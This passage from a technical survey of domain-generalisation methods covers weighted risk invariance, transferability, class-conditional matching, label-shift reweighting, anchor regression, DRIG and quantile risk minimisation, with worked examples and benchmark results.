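Eastwood and colleagues also prove a positive result for a linear model of Y and squared loss. Suppose the predictor based on the causes has the same risk in every environment, and the environments are varied enough for a certain system of quadratic equations to have only one solution. Then that predictor uniquely has the lowest risk among predictors with equal risk across environments. Unlike the theorem by Krueger and colleagues, theirs does not require particular interventions, but it still needs the noise in Y to have the same variance in every environment.

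### Weighting the losses to correct for a shift in the features

Risks can also differ when P(Y | Z) is fixed, simply because one environment contains more hard examples. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, correct for this by weighting each example before they compare the losses. They assume that the input consists of stable features X_inv and unstable features X_spu, and that in every environment

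p_e(X, Y) = p_e(X_inv) · p(Y | X_inv) · p_e(X_spu | Y)

The distribution of the stable features and the link from Y to the unstable ones can change, but P(Y | X_inv) cannot.

Take a predictor that uses only X_inv. Its expected loss r(x) on examples with X_inv = x is then the same in every environment, so its risks in environments i and j differ only because the densities of the stable features, p_i and p_j, differ. Now weight the loss on each example from environment i by p_j(x), the density of its stable features in environment j:

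R_ij = ∫ p_i(x) p_j(x) r(x) dx

Weighting the examples from environment j by p_i(x) gives R_ji, which is the same integral, so the two weighted risks are equal however far the stable features have shifted. Suppose the classifier misclassifies half of the foggy pictures and no others. The weighted risk is then 0.1 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.03 for the country with 10% fog and 0.6 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.03 for the country with 60% fog, while the unweighted risks are 0.05 and 0.30.

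If the predictor also uses the unstable features, its expected loss at a given x depends on the environment, and the weighted risks will usually differ. They can still be equal, since weights of zero would make them equal for any predictor. Wong and colleagues prove that, for linear regression in their model, every linear predictor with equal weighted risks gives the unstable features coefficients of zero, if there are more environments than unstable features and the weighted environments avoid certain coincidences.

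Other weights would also work, such as p_j(x)/p_i(x) for examples from environment i and 1 for examples from environment j. This ratio becomes very large where p_i(x) is small, which makes estimates noisy, and it requires every value of x that occurs in j to occur in i. Weighting each example by the other environment's density avoids both problems. Where the environments do not overlap, these weights are zero and training depends only on the average loss.

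The training objective replaces the variance penalty of V-REx with the squared differences between weighted risks:

minimise Σ_e R_e(f) + λ Σ_{i≠j} (R_ij(f) − R_ji(f))²

With uniform weights, this is V-REx up to a constant factor. But the weights depend on the stable features, which still have to be learned. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the density of the current representation in each environment and training the predictor with those densities held fixed. They also add a term that discourages representations for which the environments do not overlap. They offer no guarantee that this procedure converges.

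They tested the weighted penalty on Coloured MNIST, modified so that the probability of a wrong label depended on the digit. In one of the two versions, the mix of digits also differed between environments. They first computed the penalties, given here in thousandths, on simplified data where the input is just the digit and its colour. With the same mix of digits in every environment, the V-REx penalty was 0 for a predictor based on the digit and 5.4 for one based on the colour. When the mix differed, it was 1.1 for the digit and 0.4 for the colour, so V-REx favoured the colour. The weighted penalty was 0 for the digit in both versions. For the colour, it was 4.7 when the mix was the same and 0.8 when it differed.

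The results on images, averaged over five runs, follow the same pattern.

| Method | Test accuracy, same mix of digits | Test accuracy, different mixes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

This is good evidence that a shift in the stable features harms V-REx and that weighting corrects this, since the experiment isolates that shift. But Wong and colleagues selected their models on validation data from the test environment, which a learner in domain generalisation would not have. For the five real image datasets in DomainBed, they used features from networks already trained with ERM. Average accuracy was 62.5% for weighted risk invariance, 62.0% for ERM and 61.0% for V-REx, which they describe as similar.

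Weighting doesn't solve the problem in the linear model of Eastwood and colleagues. When the noise in Y changes between environments, P(Y | X₁) changes, so r(x) changes and the weighted risks of the causal predictor still differ. The method corrects for changes in how often hard examples occur, but not for changes in how hard a given example is.

### Classifiers that stay close to the best

Rather than correct the risks for differences in difficulty, one can subtract the lowest possible risk in each environment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, build a criterion on this idea. Let S be a training (source) environment and T a test (target) environment, and let R_S* and R_T* be the lowest risks in each among the classifiers under consideration. S is (δ_S, δ_T)-transferable to T if every classifier h with

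R_S(h) ≤ R_S* + δ_S

also satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_T* + δ_T

The condition covers all near-optimal classifiers, not just the one that training finds, because a learner with data only from S cannot tell which of several classifiers that do equally well in S will also do well in T.

To measure transferability, Zhang and colleagues take the largest increase in excess risk over a set Γ of classifiers, with R_S* and R_T* now the lowest risks within Γ:

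T_Γ(S‖T) = max over h in Γ of [(R_T(h) − R_T*) − (R_S(h) − R_S*)]

Rearranging the definition gives a bound on the risk in the target environment for every h in Γ:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + (R_T* − R_S*) + T_Γ(S‖T)

If the country with 10% fog is the source and the one with 60% is the target, a classifier that errs on a share a of the clear pictures has an excess risk of 0.9a in the source and 0.4a in the target. The excess risk is never higher in the target, so T_Γ(S‖T) is zero, and the bound limits the rise in the error rate to 25 percentage points, the difference between 5% and 30%. That difference is the middle term, R_T* − R_S*, which a learner cannot know for an unseen environment. Transferability ensures that a classifier's error rate stays close to the best available, but the best available error rate may be higher in the target.

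#### Why the criterion is no stronger than total variation

If two joint distributions are close in total variation, the environments are transferable to each other. For error rates, this follows from the earlier bound that no classifier's error rates in the two environments can differ by more than the total variation distance. The risk gap is the largest such difference for any classifier in Γ. A classifier's excess risks in the two environments differ by at most the difference in its risks plus the difference in the lowest risks in Γ. The lowest risks also differ by at most the risk gap, because the best classifier in one environment has a risk in the other that is higher by at most the risk gap. T_Γ(S‖T) is therefore at most twice the risk gap, and so at most twice the total variation distance.

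Zhang and colleagues prove a converse bound. If Γ contains all binary classifiers, including those that may decline to answer, the total variation distance is at most twice the risk gap. A small gap for every classifier therefore implies that the joint distributions are close, much as constant risk for every predictor implies joint invariance. The criterion becomes weaker only when Γ is limited to near-optimal classifiers.

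Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the joint distributions are far apart but the environments are still transferable. The input X lies between −1 and 1, and the label is +1 if X is negative and −1 otherwise. In the source, 10% of the examples are negative and 90% are positive. In the target, the shares are reversed. X is uniform within each half. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.8, but a classifier that splits the inputs at 0 makes no mistakes in either environment. A classifier that splits them at a small positive ρ misclassifies the inputs between 0 and ρ, which make up 0.9ρ of the source and 0.1ρ of the target. Its error rates therefore differ by 0.8ρ, which shrinks to zero as ρ does.

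The guarantee can still be weak in this example. A classifier that splits the inputs at −0.1 has an error rate of 1% in the source and 9% in the target, because negative inputs are nine times as common in the target. A similar bound holds whenever P(Y | Z) is fixed and Γ contains the best classifier on Z. For each value z, a classifier's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by a nonnegative amount that doesn't depend on the environment. The excess risk is the average of these amounts over the environment's distribution of Z. If no value of Z is more than M times as common in the target as in the source, the excess risk can grow by at most a factor of M. Conditional invariance therefore implies transferability as long as M is not too large.

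For the same reason, transferability does not help choose between Kamath and colleagues' two cues. Between θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.3, the uninformative value of X₂ becomes seven times as common, so the excess risk of a classifier on X₂ can grow at most sevenfold. The predictor f₂ has no excess risk in either environment, so the whole increase in its loss comes from the term R_T* − R_S*. A learner comparing f₁ and f₂ by their training risks would favour f₁ if it gave enough weight to equal risks, because only f₁ has the same loss in both training environments.

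#### Testing and training for transferability

Zhang and colleagues used their measure to test networks trained with other methods. They kept each network's features and searched near its final classifier for the classifier whose risks in two domains differed most. On PACS, they tested a network trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples. The search found a classifier whose accuracy was roughly unchanged on a source domain but more than 30 points lower on the target. For a network from domain-adversarial training, it found one that lost about 2 points on a source domain and about 10 on the target. CORAL, which aligns the means and covariances of the features, did better. Such a search can only disprove transferability, since failing to find a bad classifier does not show that none exists.

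Their training method, Transfer, uses the same search as a penalty. At each step it looks for a classifier near the current one with the largest gap between its highest and lowest training risks, then adjusts the features to reduce that gap and the average loss. Transfer performed well on all four datasets they tried, including PACS and a set of nearly half a million satellite images. It matched CORAL on the datasets where CORAL did well, and also did well on two where CORAL did not. But the search slows training, and on the two larger problems Zhang and colleagues started from networks that other algorithms had already trained.

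They also measured how much the class frequencies differ between the styles in PACS. The total variation distance between the label distributions is 0.37 for photographs and sketches and 0.11 for photographs and paintings. Joint invariance therefore cannot hold on this benchmark. A method that compares excess risks can still succeed there, but the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for Transfer covers only target environments whose joint distribution of features and labels is a mixture of the training distributions. The sketch distribution is not a mixture of the photograph, painting and cartoon distributions.

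## Intermediate criteria that compare features within each class

Class frequencies differ across domains in PACS, which rules out joint invariance, but the features of horses could still have the same distribution in sketches and photographs. Joint invariance is class-conditional invariance plus a fixed P(Y), so a modeller can require only the first. The blood test that detects a disease without error meets this weaker criterion, because its result given the patient's true state is the same at every hospital.

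### Fixed risks for each class

Let ρ_y be the expected loss on examples of class y:

ρ_y = E[ℓ(w(Z), y) | Y = y]

If P(Z | Y) is the same in every environment, so is each ρ_y. The risk in environment e is their average, weighted by the class frequencies:

R_e(f) = Σ_y P_e(Y = y) · ρ_y

The largest ρ_y is an upper limit on the risk, as the largest r(z) is under conditional invariance. An environment that contains only the worst class reaches this limit, so it is the worst-case risk over all class mixes. Z may take infinitely many values, some of them rare in training, but there is only one ρ_y per class, and a modeller can estimate each one from the training data.

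Suppose that in every country Z is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the training country, 90% of the animals are cows. The classifier with the lowest error rate there predicts "cow" whenever Z is above −1.1, and it misclassifies 1.8% of cows and 53.9% of camels. A classifier that uses a threshold of 0 instead misclassifies 15.9% of each class.

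| Share of cows | Error rate, cut at −1.1 | Error rate, cut at 0 | Lowest possible error rate from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 7.0% | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 48.7% | 15.9% | 7.0% |

The cut at 0 has the same risk in every country, although both P(Y, Z) and P(Y | Z) change. It also has the lowest worst-case risk of any classifier on Z, since none can do better than 15.9% in the country with equal numbers of cows and camels. A learner can find it by minimising the largest per-class risk instead of the average risk, which is group DRO with classes as the groups. Ordinary training finds the cut at −1.1, which has lower risk than the cut at 0 wherever more than 73% of the animals are cows.

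Class-conditional invariance removes only one of the two objections to joint invariance. In the examples of the foggy photographs, the noisy readings and the two camera types, the class frequencies never change, so the two conditions are the same and force the same error rates of 50%, 20% and 16.7%.

### Matching the classes during training

Li and colleagues argue for comparing features within classes because the label often determines the input. In face recognition, for example, Y is the person and each camera angle is an environment. The same picture can correspond to different people at different angles, so P(Y | X) is not stable across environments. They therefore train the features Z so that P(Z | Y) is the same in every environment.

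Their method uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity between inputs, to represent each distribution as an average point in a high-dimensional space. For each class, it penalises the spread of these points across the training environments. Averages for rare classes are noisy, so a second penalty compares whole environments after weighting each of the C classes by 1/C. Without that reweighting, a shift in class frequencies would look like a shift in the features. The method then chooses a linear map of the kernel features that keeps the classes far apart and the penalties small.

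Li and colleagues tested this on VLCS, which combines photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four older datasets. Over ten ways of splitting the four into training and test sets, their class-matching method averaged 65.0% accuracy. A plain kernel method that ignored the environments averaged 59.5%, and scatter component analysis, which also separates the classes but matches only P(Z), averaged 57.3%. The class-matching method had the best result in nine of the ten splits, and in nine of ten on a second image collection. These results favour matching within classes over matching P(Z), though all the methods used fixed features from an early image network.

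If the class frequencies change, this does not give joint invariance, but Li and colleagues expect little harm when Z is closely tied to Y. For instance, if the class centres in the normal example were at ±3 instead of ±1, a classifier tuned to 90% cows would misclassify only 0.4% of camels, and its error rate would not exceed 0.4% for any class mix.

### Estimating a new class mix

If the classes overlap more, preparing for every class mix by cutting at 0 loses nine percentage points of accuracy in the countries with 90% or 10% cows. A learner with unlabelled data from the new environment can instead estimate that environment's class mix. Tachet des Combes and colleagues develop this idea under generalised label shift, which requires only a fixed P(Z | Y).

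In the example, the classifier that cuts at −1.1 calls 98.2% of cows and 53.9% of camels "cow" in any country. Suppose that it calls 58.4% of the unlabelled pictures in a new country "cow". If π is the share of cows there, then

0.982π + 0.539(1 − π) = 0.584

so π is about 0.1. With more classes, this becomes a system of equations μ = Cw. The vector μ holds the frequency of each prediction in the new environment, C holds the joint frequencies of predictions and true classes in training, and w_y is the new frequency of class y divided by its training frequency. Inverting C can magnify sampling errors, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for the nonnegative weights that come closest to solving the system and also make the new class frequencies add up to 1.

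The learner then weights each training example by w_y. Here each cow counts one ninth as much and each camel nine times as much, which moves the best cut to +1.1 and lowers the error rate in the new country from 48.7% to 7.0%. Luo and Ren prove that the reweighted training data have the same joint distribution of Z and Y as the new environment if P(Z | Y) is the same in both environments and the weights are correct. Reweighting therefore restores the guarantee of equal risk for every classifier on Z, but only for one known environment at a time.

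Tachet des Combes and colleagues also bound the error without reweighting. Under generalised label shift, the error rates in the two environments add up to at most twice the largest per-class error in training, which follows directly from the weighted average. When the classes match only approximately, they prove that

|ε₁ − ε₂| ≤ ‖P₁(Y) − P₂(Y)‖₁ · max_y ρ_y + 2(k − 1)Δ

ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates in training and in the new environment, ρ_y is the training error on class y, k is the number of classes, and Δ is the largest change in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another. The norm is the sum of the absolute differences in class frequencies. It is 0.8 when the share of cows changes from 90% to 50%, so for the cut at −1.1 the bound on the rise in error rate is 43 percentage points, about twice the actual rise of 21.

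It is difficult to find a representation with a fixed P(Z | Y) when the new environment has no labels. The method matches the reweighted P(Z) from training to P(Z) in the new environment. This match is necessary for generalised label shift, but sufficient only under further conditions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove sufficiency when each class occupies its own region of Z and the regions are the same in both environments. But that assumption excludes the main danger, which is that cows in the new environment have the representations that camels had in training.

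They added the weights to domain-adversarial training and two similar methods. On two tasks that transfer between sets of handwritten digits, the weights raised the average accuracy of domain-adversarial training from 93.2% to 94.9%. They then removed 70% of the training examples from half of the classes, which made the class frequencies differ more. Accuracy fell to 83.2% without the weights and was 9.3 points higher with them. Over 100 digit tasks with varying class mixes, the weights always improved accuracy, and the gain grew with the difference in class frequencies, as Zhao and colleagues' lower bound would suggest. All the figures are the best test accuracy reached during training, which a learner without test labels could not identify.

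### Components that stay the same within each class

A learner with several labelled training environments can compare P(Z | Y) across them directly, so it need not rely on matching unlabelled data. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "conditionally invariant components" for features whose P(Z | Y) is the same across the training and test environments. Such features arise when Y causes X and the environments disturb only some of Y's effects.

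Their algorithm first trains a classifier with a penalty on differences in P(Z | Y) between the training environments. It then uses that classifier's predictions on unlabelled test inputs to estimate the class weights, and retrains with the same penalty and the weighted losses. Wu and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rate in the test environment is at most the sum of its weighted training error, the average error in the weights, and a measure of how much P(Z | Y) differs between training and test.

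In one simulation, three of nine features are conditionally invariant and the other six shift by random amounts. The two classes are equally common in the eleven training environments, but one class makes up 90% of the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on pooled data | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| IRM | 70.9% | 71.9% |
| Matching P(Z given Y) | 75.2% | 75.7% |
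| Matching P(Z given Y), then reweighting | 50.3% | 90.4% |

The result for matching without weights agrees closely with the per-class argument. Given the simulation's means and noise, the best classifier for equal classes that uses only the three stable features misclassifies 24.4% of each class, so its accuracy should be 75.6% for any class mix. The gain from reweighting is less impressive than it looks, since always predicting the common class would give 90% accuracy in the test environment and 50% in training. Even the best classifier on the stable features would reach only 90.8% in the test environment, because those features carry so little information.

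When Wu and colleagues shifted all the features, so that no conditionally invariant component existed, matching features within classes gave a test accuracy of 55.9%, about the same as ERM's 56.1%. A method that matched P(Z) between one training environment and the unlabelled test data reached 87.6%. The simulation kept class frequencies fixed, which removes one of the main reasons marginal matching can fail.

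Conditionally invariant components can also reveal another classifier's failure without test labels. Suppose h_inv is a classifier on such components and the class frequencies do not change, so that its error rate, ε, is the same in training and test. In either environment, the error rate of any other classifier h differs from its rate of disagreement with h_inv by at most ε. For example, suppose ε is 8%, h errs on 5% of the training data, and h disagrees with h_inv on 10% of the training inputs but 60% of the test inputs. Disagreement has risen by 50 percentage points, so the error rate of h must have risen by at least 50 − 2 · 8 = 34 points, to at least 39%. Wu and colleagues prove this bound and propose it as a check on marginal matching, which can swap the classes without any visible sign in the training loss.

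They also use the components to repair marginal matching. The learner matches the joint distribution of a new representation and the components already found, rather than the distribution of the representation alone. The components substitute for the missing labels, because a representation that swapped cows and camels would no longer have the same joint distribution with them. For linear representations in their model, with uniform class frequencies, they prove that this yields a fixed P(Z | Y) if the components have a different mean for every class.

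### Fixing only the mean prediction for each class

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose a weaker condition, which they present as the mirror image of IRM's. IRM fixes the mean of Y given the prediction, and they fix the mean prediction given Y:

E_e[f(X) | Y = y] = E_e′[f(X) | Y = y]

Their aim is to repair a flaw that appears when IRM is put into practice. Write o for the prediction f(X). Under squared loss, full IRM requires the mean of Y given o to equal o in every training environment. No environment is compared with another, but they all agree because they all meet the same standard. IRMv1, the version that people train, checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would lower the loss. It therefore requires

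E_e[oY] = E_e[o²]

The right-hand side now depends on the environment too, so meeting the condition everywhere no longer implies that anything is the same everywhere.

The two-bit example shows the consequence when the shape is wrong for 10% of pictures instead of 25%. The predictor 0.8X₁ uses only the shape and has a loss of 0.18 in every environment. The predictor 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ also uses the colour, but satisfies IRMv1's condition exactly, however often the colour is wrong. Its losses in the two training environments are 0.118 and 0.151, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective than 0.8X₁. When the colour is wrong 90% of the time, its loss is 0.382.

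The practical version of the new condition, MRI-v1, requires E_e[oY] to be the same in all training environments. For a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, this quantity is 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂ in one environment and 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ in the other, so w₂ must be zero. Huh and Baidya prove more generally that a linear predictor that satisfies MRI-v1 gives every unstable feature a coefficient of zero if there are more training environments than unstable features and the environments differ in sufficiently varied ways.

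The proof needs a fixed P(Y), which Huh and Baidya acknowledge as a limitation compared with full IRM. Under label shift, E_e[oY] can change even for a predictor that uses only stable features. Comparing the mean prediction separately within each class would avoid that problem, but the risk on each class could still vary unless the variance of the predictions also stayed constant. For example, if a predictor's outputs for Y = 1 always average 1 but have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, its mean squared error on that class is 1 and 4 respectively.

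On Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 with the usual penalty reached a test accuracy of 23% and MRI-v1 reached 63%. With the augmented Lagrangian, a better optimisation method, IRMv1 rose to 66% and MRI-v1 to 65%, so much of the gap came from how IRMv1 was optimised. IRMv1 still had a higher test loss, 0.69 against 0.64 for MRI-v1, and a network trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label had a loss of 0.58. On a synthetic task of identifying the orientation of a coarse wave overlaid with a misleading fine one, MRI-v1 reached 86% and IRMv1 77%, both with the augmented Lagrangian. Neither method did much better than ERM on VLCS or on the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. Huh and Baidya attribute this to a lack of overlap between the environments.

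### When the features cause the label

All of these methods assume that each class's features are distributed similarly in every environment, which is hard to justify when the features cause the label. Suppose exposure to a chemical raises the risk of an illness from 10% to 30% in every city, and 20% of people are exposed in one city and 60% in another. Then 43% of ill people in the first city were exposed, and 82% in the second. A rule that flags everyone exposed would wrongly flag 16% of healthy people in the first city and 54% in the second, so measuring the rule's per-class risks in one city gives no bound for the other. A learner that enforced a fixed P(Z | Y) would have to discard the exposure, even though the correct forecast for each person, 10% or 30%, is the same in both cities.

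Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, compare features within each class in a way that allows for this. In their model, some hidden features Z_c cause Y, and Y causes others, Z_e. The environment can change the distribution of the causes and the noise in the effects, and the input is an unknown mixture of both. They train two representations, Φ for the causes and Ψ for the rest, and impose three requirements:

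- P(Y | Φ) is the same in every training environment.
- Φ and Ψ are independent of each other among examples of the same class in the same environment.
- Φ and Ψ together keep all the information about Y.

The independence requirement prevents a failure that conditional invariance allows. Suppose a gene also causes the illness and is equally common in all the training cities. A representation that included the exposure without the gene could satisfy conditional invariance there, but would fail in a city where the gene was more common. If Φ left out the gene, the other two requirements would put it in Ψ. But among the ill, people who were never exposed are more likely to carry the gene, so Φ and Ψ would not be independent. Both causes must therefore go into Φ. The effects of Y, such as symptoms, can go into Ψ, since in this model they are related to the causes only through Y.

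Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that the requirements together recover the causes, unless the link between Y and its effects is also stable. In that case, the learner may put the effects into Φ and the causes into Ψ. The paper suggests a test that can reveal this case but leaves a remedy to later work.

In a simulation with one cause and one effect, their method gave the effect a coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.18 for both ERM and IRM. They then used Coloured MNIST and two-class versions of PACS and VLCS in which the image style was a misleading cue to the class. They tested on each of a dataset's three environments after training on the other two. The table shows the lowest of the three test accuracies for two versions of the method, which measure dependence between Φ and Ψ differently.

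| Method | Coloured MNIST | PACS variant | VLCS variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 31.2% | 37.9% |
| Best of the other five methods | 10.2% | 37.7% | 41.3% |
| Independence measured by covariance | 50.6% | 62.3% | 49.6% |
| Independence measured by a kernel statistic | 53.0% | 35.1% | 43.9% |

The gains in the worst case are large, but on Coloured MNIST a classifier that ignored the picture would be right about half the time, and one that used only the shape could reach 75%. Part of the gap reflects how Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the settings. For their own method they picked the model with the least dependence between Φ and Ψ on held-out data, and for the others they picked the model with the highest accuracy on the training environments. When they used data from the test environment to choose instead, IRM's lowest accuracy on Coloured MNIST rose from 10.0% to 51.0%, though their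 method's was still higher.

The drop in accuracy was clearest on the photographs in the PACS variant, where ERM classified 97.6% correctly and the covariance version 65.0%. Salaudeen and Koyejo call their method very conservative and recommend it only where the test environment may differ a good deal from the training ones.

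## Replacing the worst case with a milder target

Salaudeen and Koyejo's method loses accuracy on photographs, which is worthwhile only if very different environments really occur. Some statisticians conclude that the problem is 𝓔, the set of environments, rather than the choice of invariance. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, so a predictor designed for all of them loses accuracy under the small and moderate shifts that do occur. They propose letting the modeller choose how strong a shift to prepare for.

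### Anchor regression

Their method needs an "anchor", a variable that influences the data but that nothing else in the model influences, such as an environment label. Let r = Y − b·X be the error of a linear predictor and m_e its mean in environment e. If X and Y have mean zero in the pooled data, anchor regression solves

minimise Σ_e w_e Var_e(r) + γ Σ_e w_e m_e²

where w_e is the share of the data from environment e. The variances measure the spread of the errors within environments, and the squared means measure how far the predictor is systematically off in each one. With γ = 1 the two sums add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. With γ = 0 it ignores the systematic errors. As γ grows without limit, it pushes the mean error in every environment towards zero.

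An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues has one input and a hidden variable H that affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + ε_X, Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

X and Y could be the activities of two genes, and H the activity of a third, unobserved gene that regulates both. H and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A is +1 in one training environment, −1 in the other, and some number t in a new environment.

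Neither conditional nor joint invariance holds for X here. The mean of Y given X = x is 2x − t, and the mean of Y is t, so both change with the environment. The causal coefficient, 1, still gives a constant risk, because its error is 2H + ε_Y whatever t is. For a general coefficient b the risk is

R_t(b) = (1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

The mean error in the two training environments is ±(1 − b), so the anchor objective is this formula with γ in place of t². Its minimum is at b = 1 + 2/(γ + 2). The table gives the resulting risks.

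| Strength γ | Coefficient b | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = ±1 (training) | Risk at t = √5 | Risk at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Unlimited (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal predictor has the highest risk of the four in the training environments. It has lower risk than least squares only when t exceeds 2, and lower risk than the predictor with γ = 5 only when t exceeds about 3.5.

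Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. For every b, the anchor objective equals the largest risk over a bounded class of shifts, so minimising one minimises the other. A shift v adds a constant to the prediction error, and the risk rises by the square of that constant. The class contains the shifts for which, for every b, this square is at most γ times its average over the training environments. In the example these are the shifts with t² ≤ γ. The modeller therefore sets the size of the class through γ, while the data determine its directions. The class excludes shifts in any input that the training environments never shifted.

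The theorem also covers anchors that directly affect Y or the hidden variable H, where the causal predictor loses its advantage. In a second example, the shift acts on H, and the causal coefficient has a higher error than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift strength.

### Using changes in the noise as well

Anchor regression learns only from differences in means. If two hospitals have the same average measurements but one has noisier ones, every m_e is zero and the method reduces to least squares for any γ. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend it to such cases with a method called DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It minimises

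R_min(b) + γ Σ_e w_e (R_e(b) − R_min(b))

where R_min is the risk in the environment with the lowest risk. They assume that one training environment, the reference, has the weakest noise in every direction, so it always supplies R_min. With γ = 0 the method is least squares on the reference environment alone, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. When the environments differ only in their means, it is the same as anchor regression. The name refers to the limit of large γ, where the average gradient of the risk with respect to b must equal the gradient in the reference environment.

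With two equally weighted environments and γ = 5, the objective is 2.5R₁ − 1.5R₀, where R₀ is the reference risk. The negative weight makes this an extrapolation beyond the training environments, like Krueger and colleagues' method. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all environments whose noise exceeds the reference noise by at most γ times the average excess in training. (They measure noise by its matrix of second moments, which reflects both means and variances.)

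DRIG can cover many more directions of shift than anchor regression. With two training environments, anchor regression covers at most two directions, however many variables changed, whereas DRIG covers every direction if the second environment disturbed all the variables.

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, Y = 2X + ε_Y, and the noises in X and Y each have variance 1, with covariance 0.5. The second training environment adds a disturbance to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and so a mean square of 1.25. If a new environment adds a disturbance with a mean square of 3.125, the strongest that DRIG covers at γ = 5, the mean squared error is 0.94 for DRIG, 0.99 for anchor regression with the same γ, 1.00 for the causal coefficient and 1.08 for pooled least squares. Without any disturbance, DRIG's error is 0.89 and the causal coefficient's is still 1.00. The gains over the causal predictor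 are modest because the hidden confounding between X and Y is weak. When Shen and colleagues also let the disturbance affect Y, the causal predictor's error rose with the disturbance's strength, and DRIG had a clear advantage over all the other methods.

Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, derive a similar graded guarantee for models with random coefficients.

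None of these methods can learn γ from the training environments. When there is no data from the new environment, Shen and colleagues leave the modeller to choose γ from knowledge of the field.

### Quantile risk minimisation

A probability may be easier to choose than a shift strength, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that one can sometimes be converted into the other. If X, Y and a single anchor are jointly normal, the anchor objective is a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor, and γ = 3.84 corresponds to the 95% quantile.

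Eastwood and colleagues use this idea without a linear model. They treat environments as random draws from some distribution, for example over the hospitals that might adopt a system. The risk R_e(f) of a predictor f is then a random quantity, and quantile risk minimisation looks for the f with the smallest bound t that holds with probability α:

minimise t subject to P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

Minimising the α-quantile of the risk across environments is the worst-case problem at α = 1, except that it ignores environments with zero probability. At α = 0.5, the target is the median risk.

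Take an invented case with five equally likely countries and three classifiers, which use the landscape, the animal's shape, or a mixture of both.

| Classifier | Risks in the five countries | Mean | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.286 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Mixture | 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
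| Shape | 0.25 in all five | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The α-quantile is the smallest of the five risks such that at least a share α of the countries have a risk no higher than it. The landscape classifier has the lowest median, the mixture has the lowest 80% quantile, and the shape classifier has the lowest maximum.

If these five countries are only a sample, the largest risk among them is a poor estimate of the worst risk elsewhere. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the training risks, with a tail that extends past the largest one. The simplest choice is a normal distribution, whose α-quantile is the mean plus a multiple z of the standard deviation. As α approaches 1, z grows without limit, so the standard deviation dominates the objective and the method selects a predictor with equal training risks.

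The fitted curve matters a great deal when there are few environments. At α = 0.8, z is 0.84, and the normal fit puts the quantile at 0.59 for the landscape classifier, 0.30 for the mixture and 0.25 for shape. The fit therefore selects the shape classifier, although the mixture had the lowest raw quantile. More data from the same countries would not show which choice is better. If a fifth of all countries are of some difficult type, a random sample of five includes none of them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

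Datasets with many environments are the better test. Eastwood and colleagues trained on photos from 243 camera traps in the iWildCam dataset and tested on photos from 48 others. The table shows the cross-entropy loss across the test cameras.

| Method | Mean | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
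| Quantile method, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The quantile method improved the tail, as intended. It also improved the mean, which its objective does not guarantee, and the paper suggests that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample. On a molecular dataset with more than 40,000 test environments, the results were closer to the theory. ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for the quantile method at α = 0.99, but its worst loss was 16.0 against 7.2.

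α can be interpreted as a probability of success only if training and test environments are independent draws from the same distribution, which Eastwood and colleagues concede is rarely true. They suggest making it true by design, for instance by choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data and then deploying the system in all American hospitals. This plan would not cover hospitals that open later.

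### When the training data leave the risk open

Anchor regression and DRIG guarantee nothing about directions in which the training environments never differed. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do there. In their linear model,

X = A_e + η, Y = β*·X + ξ

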